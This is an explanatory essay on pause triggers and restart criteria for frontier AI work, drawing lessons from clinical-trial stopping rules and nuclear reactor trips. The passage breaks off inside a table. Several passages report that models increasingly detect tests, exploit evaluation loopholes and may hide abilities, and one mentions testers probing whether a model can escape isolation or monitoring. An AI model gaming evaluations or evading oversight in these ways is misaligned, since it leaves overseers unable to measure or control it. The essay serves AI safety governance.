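# Pause triggers and restart criteria for frontier AI development

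## The parts of a pause rule

A pause rule is an AI developer's written commitment to stop certain work when a certain observation (the trigger) turns up, and to resume only after showing that certain conditions (the restart criteria) hold. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, began to publish such commitments in 2023. Anthropic has since rewritten its own, and OpenAI halted parts of its work twice in 2026. For someone who doesn't trust the developer, a pause rule is useful only if an outsider can tell whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company then did what it promised. Very little of the wording that companies have published makes this possible.

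### What a pause can stop

Developers start building a frontier model with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. Post-training follows, and much of it consists of reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools and the ability to execute code, and receives a reward signal when it succeeds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability gains increasingly come from post-training. Along the way, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. The developer's own staff often use the model first (internal deployment), before the developer releases it to customers.

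A pause can stop any one of these activities and leave the others running. A company that postpones a release can keep training the next model. One that stops its RL runs may still use its existing model to write code. Stopping everything would also stop evaluations, since they require using the model, and without them nobody learns whether it is safe to start again.

The same dangerous ability can require a developer to stop different activities, depending on which safeguard is missing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considers a model that could help people build biological weapons. If the developer can't keep users from getting that help, it must not deploy the model, even inside the company. If the developer can't protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network)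 from thieves, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves.

### A vague promise, rewritten

"We will pause if risks become unacceptable" sounds like a pause rule, yet no one could ever show that a company had broken it. The company decides what the risks are, how much is acceptable, what pausing means and when the pause is over. A complete rule has nine parts: the quantity observed, the procedure for measuring it, the trigger value, the activities that stop, the deadline for stopping them, the person who decides, the outside check, the procedure for changing the rule, and the restart criteria. Suppose a developer worried about cyberattacks adds these to the sentence one by one. (The developer and its numbers are invented.)

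It begins with "risks", which can't be measured directly, so the developer substitutes a quantity that can be: the number of simulated company networks, out of 40, that its model can take over without human help. This settles which risks the sentence refers to. Many real companies haven't chosen such a quantity. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety documents of twelve companies and found that most rely on thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

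The rule also has to specify the measuring procedure, because two honest testers can get very different results for the same model. Suppose the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on every network. A tester who allows one attempt at each will expect it to take 4 of the 40. A tester who allows ten independent attempts, and counts a network as taken if any of them succeeds, will expect it to take about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10), or 26 networks. So the rule has to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model gets, and whether testers first remove its training to refuse harmful requests, as someone who stole the weights could. It also has to fix how often the tests happen. Stelling and colleagues gave full marks for evaluation frequency only to Anthropic, which tied its tests both to elapsed time and to growth in computing power. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less.

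The developer sets the trigger value at 8 networks out of 40, with ten attempts at each, before anyone has seen a score. This number replaces the word "unacceptable". People can still argue that 8 is too high or too low, but they have to do so before anyone knows whose plans the threshold will disrupt.

The developer defines "pause" as stopping all RL runs on the model and all use of it, inside or outside the company, except for safety testing. It also sets a 24-hour deadline, because otherwise it could agree that it must stop but still finish the training run first.

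The rule should say who gives the order to pause and whether anyone may refuse it. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, "including accepting residual risks" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues). A company that keeps this power can reach its own trigger and continue without breaking a promise. In the invented rule, the head of safety gives the order and the chief executive can't cancel it.

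All of this still depends on the developer's own report of its score. An outside evaluator can repeat the test to settle whether 8 networks were really compromised, provided the evaluator is free to publish the result. All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

Another part of a pause rule specifies who may edit it. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI may have had good reasons for the change. A procedure requiring notice, published reasons and someone else's approval would let outsiders judge whether it did.

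Finally, the pause needs an end. Without restart criteria a company can resume after a week because it feels better about the risk, and its critics can insist that no evidence will ever be enough. The developer therefore writes down what it must show, to whom, and to what standard. (The most developed form of such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) Put together, the sentence now reads:

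> Every four weeks, and whenever the computing power used for RL doubles, we test our most capable model on 40 simulated company networks, with ten attempts at each and its refusal training removed. If it takes over eight or more networks, we stop all RL runs on it within 24 hours, along with every use of it except safety testing. The head of safety gives the order, and no one may overrule it. An outside evaluator repeats the test within ten days and publishes the result without needing our approval. We may loosen this rule only with the board's consent, published reasons and 90 days' notice, and never during a pause. We restart after the evaluator's testers have tried and failed for two weeks to get the model out of its isolated network or past our monitoring.

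The simulated networks may be easier or harder than real ones, and the evaluator may depend on the developer for income.

### False alarms and missed stops

A trigger can fail by causing a pause when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by not causing one when there is (a missed stop). A false alarm wastes computing time and delays useful products. It may also help a less careful rival get ahead, and after two or three false alarms the staff will press for a looser rule. A missed stop allows the harm that a pause would have prevented, which may be irreversible in the case of an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes control.

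Lowering the invented trigger from 8 networks to 4 would buy fewer missed stops at the price of more false alarms. How far to go depends on what each error costs. Write F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the cost of a missed stop, and p for the probability, given the test result, that carrying on would lead to the harm. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

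If missing a necessary pause is 99 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily, the developer should pause once the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. A developer that waits until the probability exceeds 50 percent is treating the two errors as equally bad.

The formula assumes that pausing prevents the harm. If a rival would cause the same harm a month later, the case for pausing alone is weaker. Restart criteria also affect the result by changing F. A company that can clear up a false alarm in ten days can justify a far more sensitive trigger than one whose pause has no defined end.

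Only a better test reduces both errors. METR warned in 2023 that evaluators might not be able to build measures that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Lowering the trigger value only partly solves this, since a model that hides an ability may score zero. Governments face the same trade-off, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

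### The if-then commitment

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed responsible scaling policies in September 2023. Each developer would publish the limits beyond which further scaling looked unsafe, the protections it relied on, how it would evaluate its models, how it would respond if a model passed the limits, and how it would stay accountable, including by allowing outside critique and avoiding hasty changes to the policy. METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would halt only if dangerous capabilities appeared. The outline is weakest on restarting, because it has the developer pause until protective measures are "sufficiently improved" but does not specify who judges that.

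It also contains an exception for a developer that considers the risk from rivals' scaling unacceptably high and has exhausted other remedies. In some scenarios, that developer may continue scaling, but it must tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the exception and that its own scaling is no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient in any case, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

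Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced jointly with South Korea. The signatories undertook to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The commitments left each company to define the thresholds that would trigger this response. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would set the level of risk it deemed intolerable and publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

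Four more companies joined, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published other kinds of documents. Bengio and colleagues count the spread of these frameworks among the main developments of 2025. They add that most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

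Most of the frameworks share a form that people in the field call an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a capability threshold, then the developer must have safeguards of a stated strength. OpenAI's framework has two levels. At "High" capability the company requires safeguards before it deploys the model, and at "Critical" it requires them during development as well. A pause comes in only at one remove, when the developer has crossed the threshold and can't supply the safeguards. A company with strong enough safeguards can pass every capability threshold it has written and keep going, in full compliance. (The invented rule above is stricter, since it stops the work first and asks for the safeguards afterwards.)

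Half of the trigger in an if-then commitment is therefore a measurement of safeguards, but that half has almost no numerical thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as a possible threshold, that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) should succeed less than 1 percent of the time. No company scored above 10 percent for measurable standards of this kind.

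California's Senate Bill 53 gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises nothing definite has little to violate. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to Stelling and colleagues, each violation of a company's own framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

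### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They graded each company on each criterion, using a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent. A grade of 25 percent means the company has partially addressed the criterion, with sparse detail, and 50 percent means it has a structured approach with important gaps. A commitment worded "we may" gets a lower grade than one worded "we will". One researcher proposed the grades in this part of the study, and two others checked them for consistency.

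Under one criterion, a company earned full marks only if it committed to pausing development or deployment whenever it could not show that its safeguards met the required level. It also had to describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. The table shows the grades beside METR's simpler count of which frameworks contain any conditions for halting development or deployment.

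| Company | Grade for halting policy | Conditions for halting development | Conditions for halting deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 50% | yes | yes |
| Meta | 50% | yes | yes |
| xAI | 50% | no | yes |
| G42 | 25% | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | 25% | yes | yes |
| Amazon | 25% | no | yes |
| NVIDIA | 25% | yes | no |
| Magic | 25% | yes | no |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | yes | yes |
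| Naver | 10% | no | yes |
| Cohere | 0% | no | no |

The four policies with the best grades have different defects. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds but does not address withdrawing a model. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version graded, committed to pausing the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but its language about deployment was weaker. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Meta's promise to stop is clear, but it applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could cease to apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable".

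xAI's sentence gets the same grade as OpenAI's, which is hard to explain because it says "may" and relies on two undefined adjectives. Part of the reason may be that the scale has no step between 25 and 50 percent, and Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable graders could differ. Google DeepMind's framework is the clearest opposite case. METR finds both kinds of halting condition in it, but the stricter reading gives them 10 percent, since a framework can mention a halt without binding anyone to it.

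This hardly affects the overall rankings, because the study's weights make the halting criterion about 3 percent of a company's total. Anthropic's leading score of 34 percent and the median of 18 percent are therefore poor measures of pause rules in particular. The grades are also based on what companies have written rather than how they behave. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

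## Clinical trials: stopping rules set before the data arrive

The developer in the invented example fixed its trigger at 8 networks before anyone had seen a score. Medical researchers have a statistical reason for doing the same. In a randomised trial, investigators randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to the standard one or a placebo. The results come in over months or years, and it would be wrong to keep giving patients the worse treatment once it is clear which one that is, so investigators look at the data before the trial ends. But each additional look raises the probability of seeing an impressive difference by chance, even when the two treatments are equally good.

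For a long time, most investigators checked interim results without a stopping rule. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. In 33 trials, investigators had analysed results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none, formal or informal.

### What five looks do to a 5 percent error rate

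Researchers usually summarise a comparison with a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. By convention, they call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. If two treatments are equally good, researchers who test once, at the end of the trial, will therefore wrongly declare a difference 5 percent of the time.

Now suppose they also test halfway through. The chance of at least one false positive is 5 percent plus 5 percent, minus the chance that both tests give false positives. If the tests were independent, both would do so only 0.25 percent of the time, and the total would be 9.75 percent. But the final test includes all the patients from the halfway test, so a chance result at halfway tends to carry over. Both tests give false positives about 2 percent of the time, and the total is about 8 percent.

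The same reasoning covers five looks. Divide the patients into five equal batches, and let X₁ to X₅ be the standardised difference between the treatments in each batch. If the treatments are equally good, these are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The test statistic at look k is

Z_k = (X₁ + … + X_k) / √k,

and the correlation between look j and a later look k is √(j/k). The fourth and fifth looks have a correlation of 0.89, so the fifth adds little fresh opportunity for error. Five independent tests would give a false positive 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^5). For accumulating data, Pocock puts the figure at 14 percent. It rises to 19 percent with ten looks and 25 percent with twenty, and anyone who never stops looking is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

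### Three boundaries and a budget

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each analysis, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at about 5 percent. Statisticians have proposed several ways to divide that 5 percent among the analyses. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the three best-known boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced analyses. The table gives the p-value that a result must fall below at each one.

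| Look | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 | 0.0084 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 | 0.0226 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 | 0.0413 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. It makes early stopping fairly easy, but the final analysis must meet a much stricter threshold than 0.05. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which compares the running sum X₁ + … + X_k with the same fixed value at every look. With five looks, Z_k must exceed 2.04 × √(5/k), which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. It is very hard to stop such a trial early, when a few patients can change the result, and the final test is close to the ordinary 0.05 test. The Haybittle–Peto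 boundary is the simplest. It requires a p-value below 0.001 at each interim look and below 0.05 at the last. With five looks, its total error can't exceed 4 × 0.001 + 0.05, or 5.4 percent, and most users ignore the excess over 5 percent.

The choice of boundary can decide what a trial concludes. Pocock illustrates his method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating it as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination (34 percent) and 31 of 59 on the other (53 percent). The p-value is about 0.039, which is above Pocock's boundary of 0.0158, and he calls the result "interesting but inconclusive". But it is below O'Brien and Fleming's 0.0413 and Haybittle and Peto's 0.05, so an investigator who picked the boundary after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion.

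All three boundaries require the investigators to know in advance how many looks they will take and when. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this restriction with a spending function. The investigators commit in advance to a curve, α(t), the total false-positive risk they may use by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. The curve starts at 0 and reaches 0.05 when t is 1. If they look at times t₁ and t₂, they set the second boundary so that, when the treatments are equal, the chance of crossing it without having crossed the first is α(t₂) − α(t₁).

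The simplest curve is α(t) = 0.05t. A look at 30 percent of the data spends 1.5 of the 5 percentage points. If something worrying then happens and the investigators want an unscheduled look at 53 percent, that look spends another 1.15 points, leaving 2.35 for the rest of the trial. They can change the number and timing of looks midway as long as they don't change the curve. They shouldn't add looks because the last result was close to the boundary, since the schedule would then depend on the data. Other curves approximate the Pocock or O'Brien–Fleming boundaries.

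### Benefit, futility and harm

These boundaries deal mainly with stopping for benefit, when the new treatment is so clearly better that it would be wrong to withhold it. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial that tested surgical removal of clots in stroke patients. The investigators planned a first analysis once a quarter of the patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, with a one-sided boundary of 0.0125. At that analysis, based on 174 of the planned 690 patients, the p-value was 0.004, and the investigators stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had entered the trial, and the estimated benefit hardly changed when the investigators analysed all of them.

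Stopping for futility means ending a trial early because it is very unlikely to show an effect. An American trial of intensive glucose control after stroke, planned for 1,400 patients, stopped for this reason after 1,151 had enrolled. In each group, about 21 percent of patients did well. Stopping for futility can't produce a false claim that a treatment works, but it can cause researchers to abandon a treatment that does work.

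The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, says in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) that it is usually appropriate to require less evidence to stop a trial for apparent harm than for benefit. A missed stop harms patients more than a false alarm does. The guidance also accepts that repeated checks for harm will sometimes find harm that isn't there.

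Ciolino and colleagues advise against treating any of these boundaries as binding. The plan for the glucose trial, for example, allowed the trial to continue past its futility boundary if other information supported doing so. Continuing past a benefit boundary doesn't increase the risk of a false claim of success, but stopping just short of it and declaring success does. Continuing past a harm boundary is the dangerous override, and an AI developer with a product to ship would be tempted to do the equivalent. Advisory boundaries work in medicine only because of the people who advise on whether a trial should stop.

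### The committee that sees the results

The people running a trial normally shouldn't know which treatment is ahead. Pocock warned that doctors who keep seeing interim results may react to differences that are interesting but not significant, so he recommended some secrecy. Most large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group that reviews the accumulating results and tells the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop.

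The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the members of the data monitoring committee. According to the FDA guidance, they should include clinicians who know the disease, a biostatistician and, for trials with unusually high risks, perhaps an ethicist. Apart from their fee, they should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. The agency also advises against appointing people known to hold strong views on the treatment.

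In closed sessions the committee sees outcomes separated by treatment group. An independent statistician prepares these figures, and only the statistician and the committee should have access to them. The sponsor may attend the open sessions, which cover topics such as recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork. If the committee recommends no change, its report to the sponsor may be a single sentence saying so, to keep the sponsor from learning which group is doing better.

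A written charter fixes the committee's meeting schedule, the data its members will see and the recommendations they can make. The FDA wants the charter agreed before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Committee members should not redesign the trial, because they know the results. If outside news, such as a death in a trial of a similar drug, makes a change necessary, the sponsor should propose it, because the sponsor hasn't seen the comparison and so doesn't know whom the change would help. In an AI company, the same executives usually see the test scores and approve the policy.

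The committee still has to use judgement. A boundary applies to one outcome, such as death, but a treatment may reduce deaths and also damage the kidneys. Members may ask for unplanned analyses, and they weigh evidence from other trials. Pocock thought the final decision would always be subjective, with the statistics as a primary factor.

The committee makes recommendations, but the sponsor decides whether to follow them. OpenAI's leadership has the same power under its own framework, which lets it accept "residual risks". Unlike OpenAI, a drug company can be overruled by the FDA, which can stop the trial and may ask to see the committee's minutes once the trial is over. American regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't consent. For other trials, sponsors use one because the FDA recommends it and because a trial without one is less credible.

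### A trial that stopped for harm

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test this. The trial was designed to include about 4,400 people, and its monitoring board planned to meet twice a year.

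The investigators first gave each patient the drugs to see whether one of them suppressed the irregular beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to either that drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 patients had entered the main trial. Every one of them had therefore already responded to a drug, by the measure doctors were using at the time.

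On April 11 the board reviewed the data and found, "to its surprise", that the drugs were killing people, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). A simple comparison of the two death rates gives a p-value of roughly 0.0001, which would have crossed even the Haybittle–Peto boundary.

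The investigators stopped testing those two drugs but continued testing the third, moricizine. The final data confirmed the result. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

Only a comparison group could show that the drugs caused the excess deaths. The patients had damaged hearts and some would have died whatever they took, so a doctor who lost one would have blamed the disease. CAST also shows the danger of basing a stopping rule on a convenient substitute for the outcome that matters, since the drugs would have looked successful throughout under a rule based on suppressing irregular heartbeats.

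### A trial that went on

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a partial form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the missing gene, and he died four days later. The trial was meant to find a safe dose, so successive groups of volunteers received larger amounts.

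The trial's protocol required the researchers to stop if side effects exceeded set limits. The US Department of Justice later alleged that earlier volunteers had suffered toxic reactions that should have ended the study, but that it continued, and that reports to the FDA and other overseers misrepresented the clinical findings. The university and Children's National Medical Center in Washington settled the case in 2005 for a little over $1 million between them, without admitting the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

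If the allegations are right, the trigger was adequate and the reading had already passed it. The trial lacked anyone outside the research team who could see the reading at the time. The FDA did not suspend the institute's gene-therapy trials until January 2000, four months after the death.

### Who may restart a trial

The FDA suspends a trial by issuing a clinical hold under section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). No new patients may enter the trial, and those already in it should come off the drug unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. Among other grounds, the FDA can impose a hold if the trial poses an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury, or if the sponsor hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. The second ground lets the FDA act without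 proving danger, so a company gains nothing by leaving its product unexamined. By contrast, AI developers' if-then commitments mostly require action only after a test has found a dangerous capability.

The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but it must give the sponsor written reasons within 30 days. To have the hold lifted, the sponsor must respond to every deficiency the FDA identified. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, either removing the hold or maintaining it, with reasons. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the trial may not resume until the FDA tells the sponsor that the hold is over, even if the 30 days have passed.

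The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug has the power to lift a hold, and FDA procedure does not let the director delegate it further. A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask for reconsideration. The FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products will continue a hold if the sponsor's response to it reveals a new deficiency. If every study of a drug stays on hold for a year, the agency may declare the application inactive.

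Sponsors also have a duty to end the trials concerned once they determine that their drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk. They must do so as soon as possible, and within five working days at the latest. Because the deadline runs from the sponsor's own determination, a sponsor can postpone it by delaying that determination.

The hold is a much better model for restarting AI work than anything in the frameworks described above. It specifies who decides and sets a deadline for the reply, and the company can't treat silence as consent. But it doesn't set a scientific standard for "satisfies the agency", and two competent regulators can apply different standards to the same event.

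On September 6, 2020, AstraZeneca paused its trials of a Covid-19 vaccine worldwide after a British volunteer developed an unexplained neurological illness. An independent committee reviewed the case and advised the British regulator that it was safe to continue, and the UK trials resumed six days later, on September 12. Trials in Brazil, South Africa and India resumed within days. The US trial stayed on hold for almost seven weeks, until October 23, when the FDA allowed it to restart after reviewing safety data from the trials around the world.

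Neither the British nor the American regulator waited for certainty about the cause. The University of Oxford, which had developed the vaccine with AstraZeneca, told volunteers that a link between the illness and the vaccine was either unlikely or could not be confirmed or ruled out. Critics can use the same evidence to argue that the British were hasty or that the Americans were slow. If an AI company's only restart criterion were "when the evidence shows it is safe", the company and its critics would be open to the same kind of dispute, with no regulator to settle it.

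### Twenty checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and may test each one for dangerous abilities. Suppose a company tests 20 checkpoints of a harmless model, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, so the company has a 64 percent chance of at least one unnecessary pause.

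The 64 percent figure assumes that checkpoints are independent, which is the worst case. Successive checkpoints are similar, and if the company uses the same tasks each time, a flaw in those tasks may trip the alarm at every checkpoint or at none. The true chance of at least one false alarm is therefore somewhere between 5 and 64 percent. Pocock's table doesn't give the exact figure, because a trial keeps adding patients to a test of the same drug, while a model changes between checkpoints. Because of those changes, a clean result at checkpoint 11 is weak evidence about checkpoint 12.

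The textbook correction is to make each test stricter. To bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5 percent, the company has to cut the rate at each checkpoint to 0.26 percent, which makes missed stops more likely. Suppose a dangerous model scores, on average, three standard errors above a harmless one. A trigger with a 5 percent false-alarm rate catches it 91 percent of the time at any one checkpoint. The stricter trigger catches it 58 percent of the time. For a developer that considers a missed stop 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the additional missed stops far outweigh the false alarms avoided.

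The company would do better to keep the sensitive trigger and, whenever it goes off, hold the training run and repeat the test on fresh tasks. A harmless model would set off two independent alarms in a row with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, about the same as under the strict trigger. The dangerous model would set off both 83 percent of the time. The improvement comes from the extra data, and it requires a short hold at about one harmless checkpoint in 20. The company must commit in advance to retesting and to the number of retests. Otherwise it can keep retesting until a dangerous model passes, the reverse of Pocock's problem.

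Both fields also face delays. In Pocock's lymphoma example, a tumour could take weeks to respond, so each analysis covered patients treated some time earlier while new ones kept arriving. An RL run also continues while testers work on a checkpoint, so by the time they report, the model they tested is no longer the newest. Reactor engineers allow for such delays by setting the trigger short of the danger point.

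### Where the comparison fails

The investigators in CAST could attribute the extra deaths to the drugs because 725 similar people were taking a placebo. AI developers can also use control groups for narrow questions, for example by randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a task with or without a model's help. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had not trained the model, so nobody can measure its effect on the frequency of catastrophes by comparison.

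No one can sample catastrophes at random, either. If a model does something dangerous with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing nothing in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so a clean record over 3,000 test tasks rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above 1 in 1,000. A model with that record that performs a million tasks a day could still do something dangerous a thousand times a day. Even this weak assurance holds only if the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones. Patients in a trial are seldom a perfect sample of future patients, but they do have the disease. A simulated theft of a model's weights may resemble a real one only slightly, and the worst events may come from situations that no tester thought to simulate.

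The last difference is that an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Drug trials conceal who is getting the real drug because patients and doctors behave differently when they know. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an AI developer may have to conceal the test from the model itself. The boundaries in the table above guard against chance errors, which go in both directions and shrink as data accumulate. They don't help if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, because that makes every score too favorable, and further looks at the data would not correct it.

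## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown and permission to restart

A reactor can be damaged in minutes, while a clinical trial's monitoring committee can take weeks to weigh its evidence. Engineers therefore automate the decision to stop a reactor and leave the decision to restart it to people. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, uranium fuel heats water under high pressure. Dropping rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American plants and must approve the limits that trigger a trip.

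### From the danger to the setpoint

Designers of a trip, or automatic shutdown, start from the barriers that hold radioactive material in, such as the metal tubes around the fuel and the vessel and pipes that carry the cooling water. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a safety limit as a bound that a measured variable must stay within to protect those barriers. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005) for Westinghouse reactors contain two safety limits, one for the core and one for coolant pressure.

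To decide when a trip should start, engineers simulate the worst accidents the plant must withstand. They find the analytical limit, which is the last point at which a trip would still keep the measured variable below its safety limit. They then subtract an allowance for instrument error to get the setpoint, the reading at which the trip starts.

Take an invented plant with a safety limit of 2,500 pounds per square inch (psi). In its worst accident, pressure rises by 50 psi a second, and the rods take two seconds to stop the rise. Pressure climbs another 100 psi in that time, so the analytical limit is 2,400 psi. The gauge covers a range of 1,000 psi and has four sources of error:

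- The sensor is accurate to within 10 psi.
- The equipment that technicians use to calibrate it can be off by 5 psi.
- Its reading can drift by 10 psi in the 24 months between calibrations.
- The heat of an accident makes it read 5 psi too low.

The first three errors are random and independent, so they are unlikely all to be at their worst in the same direction. Engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root. The heat error always goes the same way, so they add it in full:

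√(10² + 5² + 10²) + 5 = 15 + 5 = 20 psi.

The trip must therefore start at 2,380 psi or below. If the plant normally runs at 2,250 psi, this leaves a margin of at most 130 psi for avoiding unnecessary trips, and a more cautious allowance would reduce it.

The drift figure depends on how it is calculated, and regulators and industry have long discussed which method to use. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) gives the example of a manufacturer that specifies drift of 0.25 percent of the instrument's range per six months, for an instrument that will run for 24 months. If the drift continues in the same direction, it reaches 1 percent of the range, or 10 psi here. If each six months' drift is independent of the last, the square-root method gives 5 psi, and the total allowance falls to about 17 psi.

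The industry standard that the NRC endorsed in 2021 requires each random allowance to cover the true error with 95 percent probability, at a 95 percent confidence level. If engineers have too little data for that, they must use a bounding value and document why. Under the standard, engineers should lean towards a large estimate of error when they choose the setpoint, but towards a small one when they decide whether a gauge has passed its calibration check, because a generous tolerance would let a failing gauge pass.

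### Two votes out of four

A single gauge can fail, so reactors commonly have four sensors for an important variable and trip when any two of them signal danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real excursion and a 1 percent chance of signalling a false one. If they fail independently, the number of signals required has these effects:

| Signals needed for a trip | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
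|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.000001% | 3.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

Requiring two of four sensors to agree before a shutdown makes both missed and false shutdowns far less likely than relying on a single sensor. It also lets technicians take one sensor out of service for testing without losing protection.

The protection system can itself lose power, so engineers design it to trip the reactor when that happens. At Westinghouse plants such as Salem, in New Jersey, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the current for the magnets passes through two circuit breakers. Opening either breaker drops the rods. Each breaker has a small device, the undervoltage attachment, that opens the breaker if the device loses power. The protection system trips the reactor by cutting that power, so a severed wire also causes a trip.

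NRC regulations incorporate an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires a protective action such as a reactor trip to run to completion once it starts. Only a deliberate act by the operator can then return the system to normal, so the control rods stay in even if the pressure reading that caused the trip falls back to normal. Otherwise, a reading that hovered around the setpoint could start and cancel the trip repeatedly.

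### A clock that starts with doubt

Each plant's technical specifications set out its safety limits, its automatic settings and the equipment that must be working while it runs. Once the NRC approves them, they are attached to the operating licence. The most useful part for drafting a pause rule is the "limiting condition for operation", the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. If the plant doesn't meet the condition, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit.

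In the modern format, each entry names a condition, a required action and a completion time. A simplified, invented entry for the four pressure sensors might read:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
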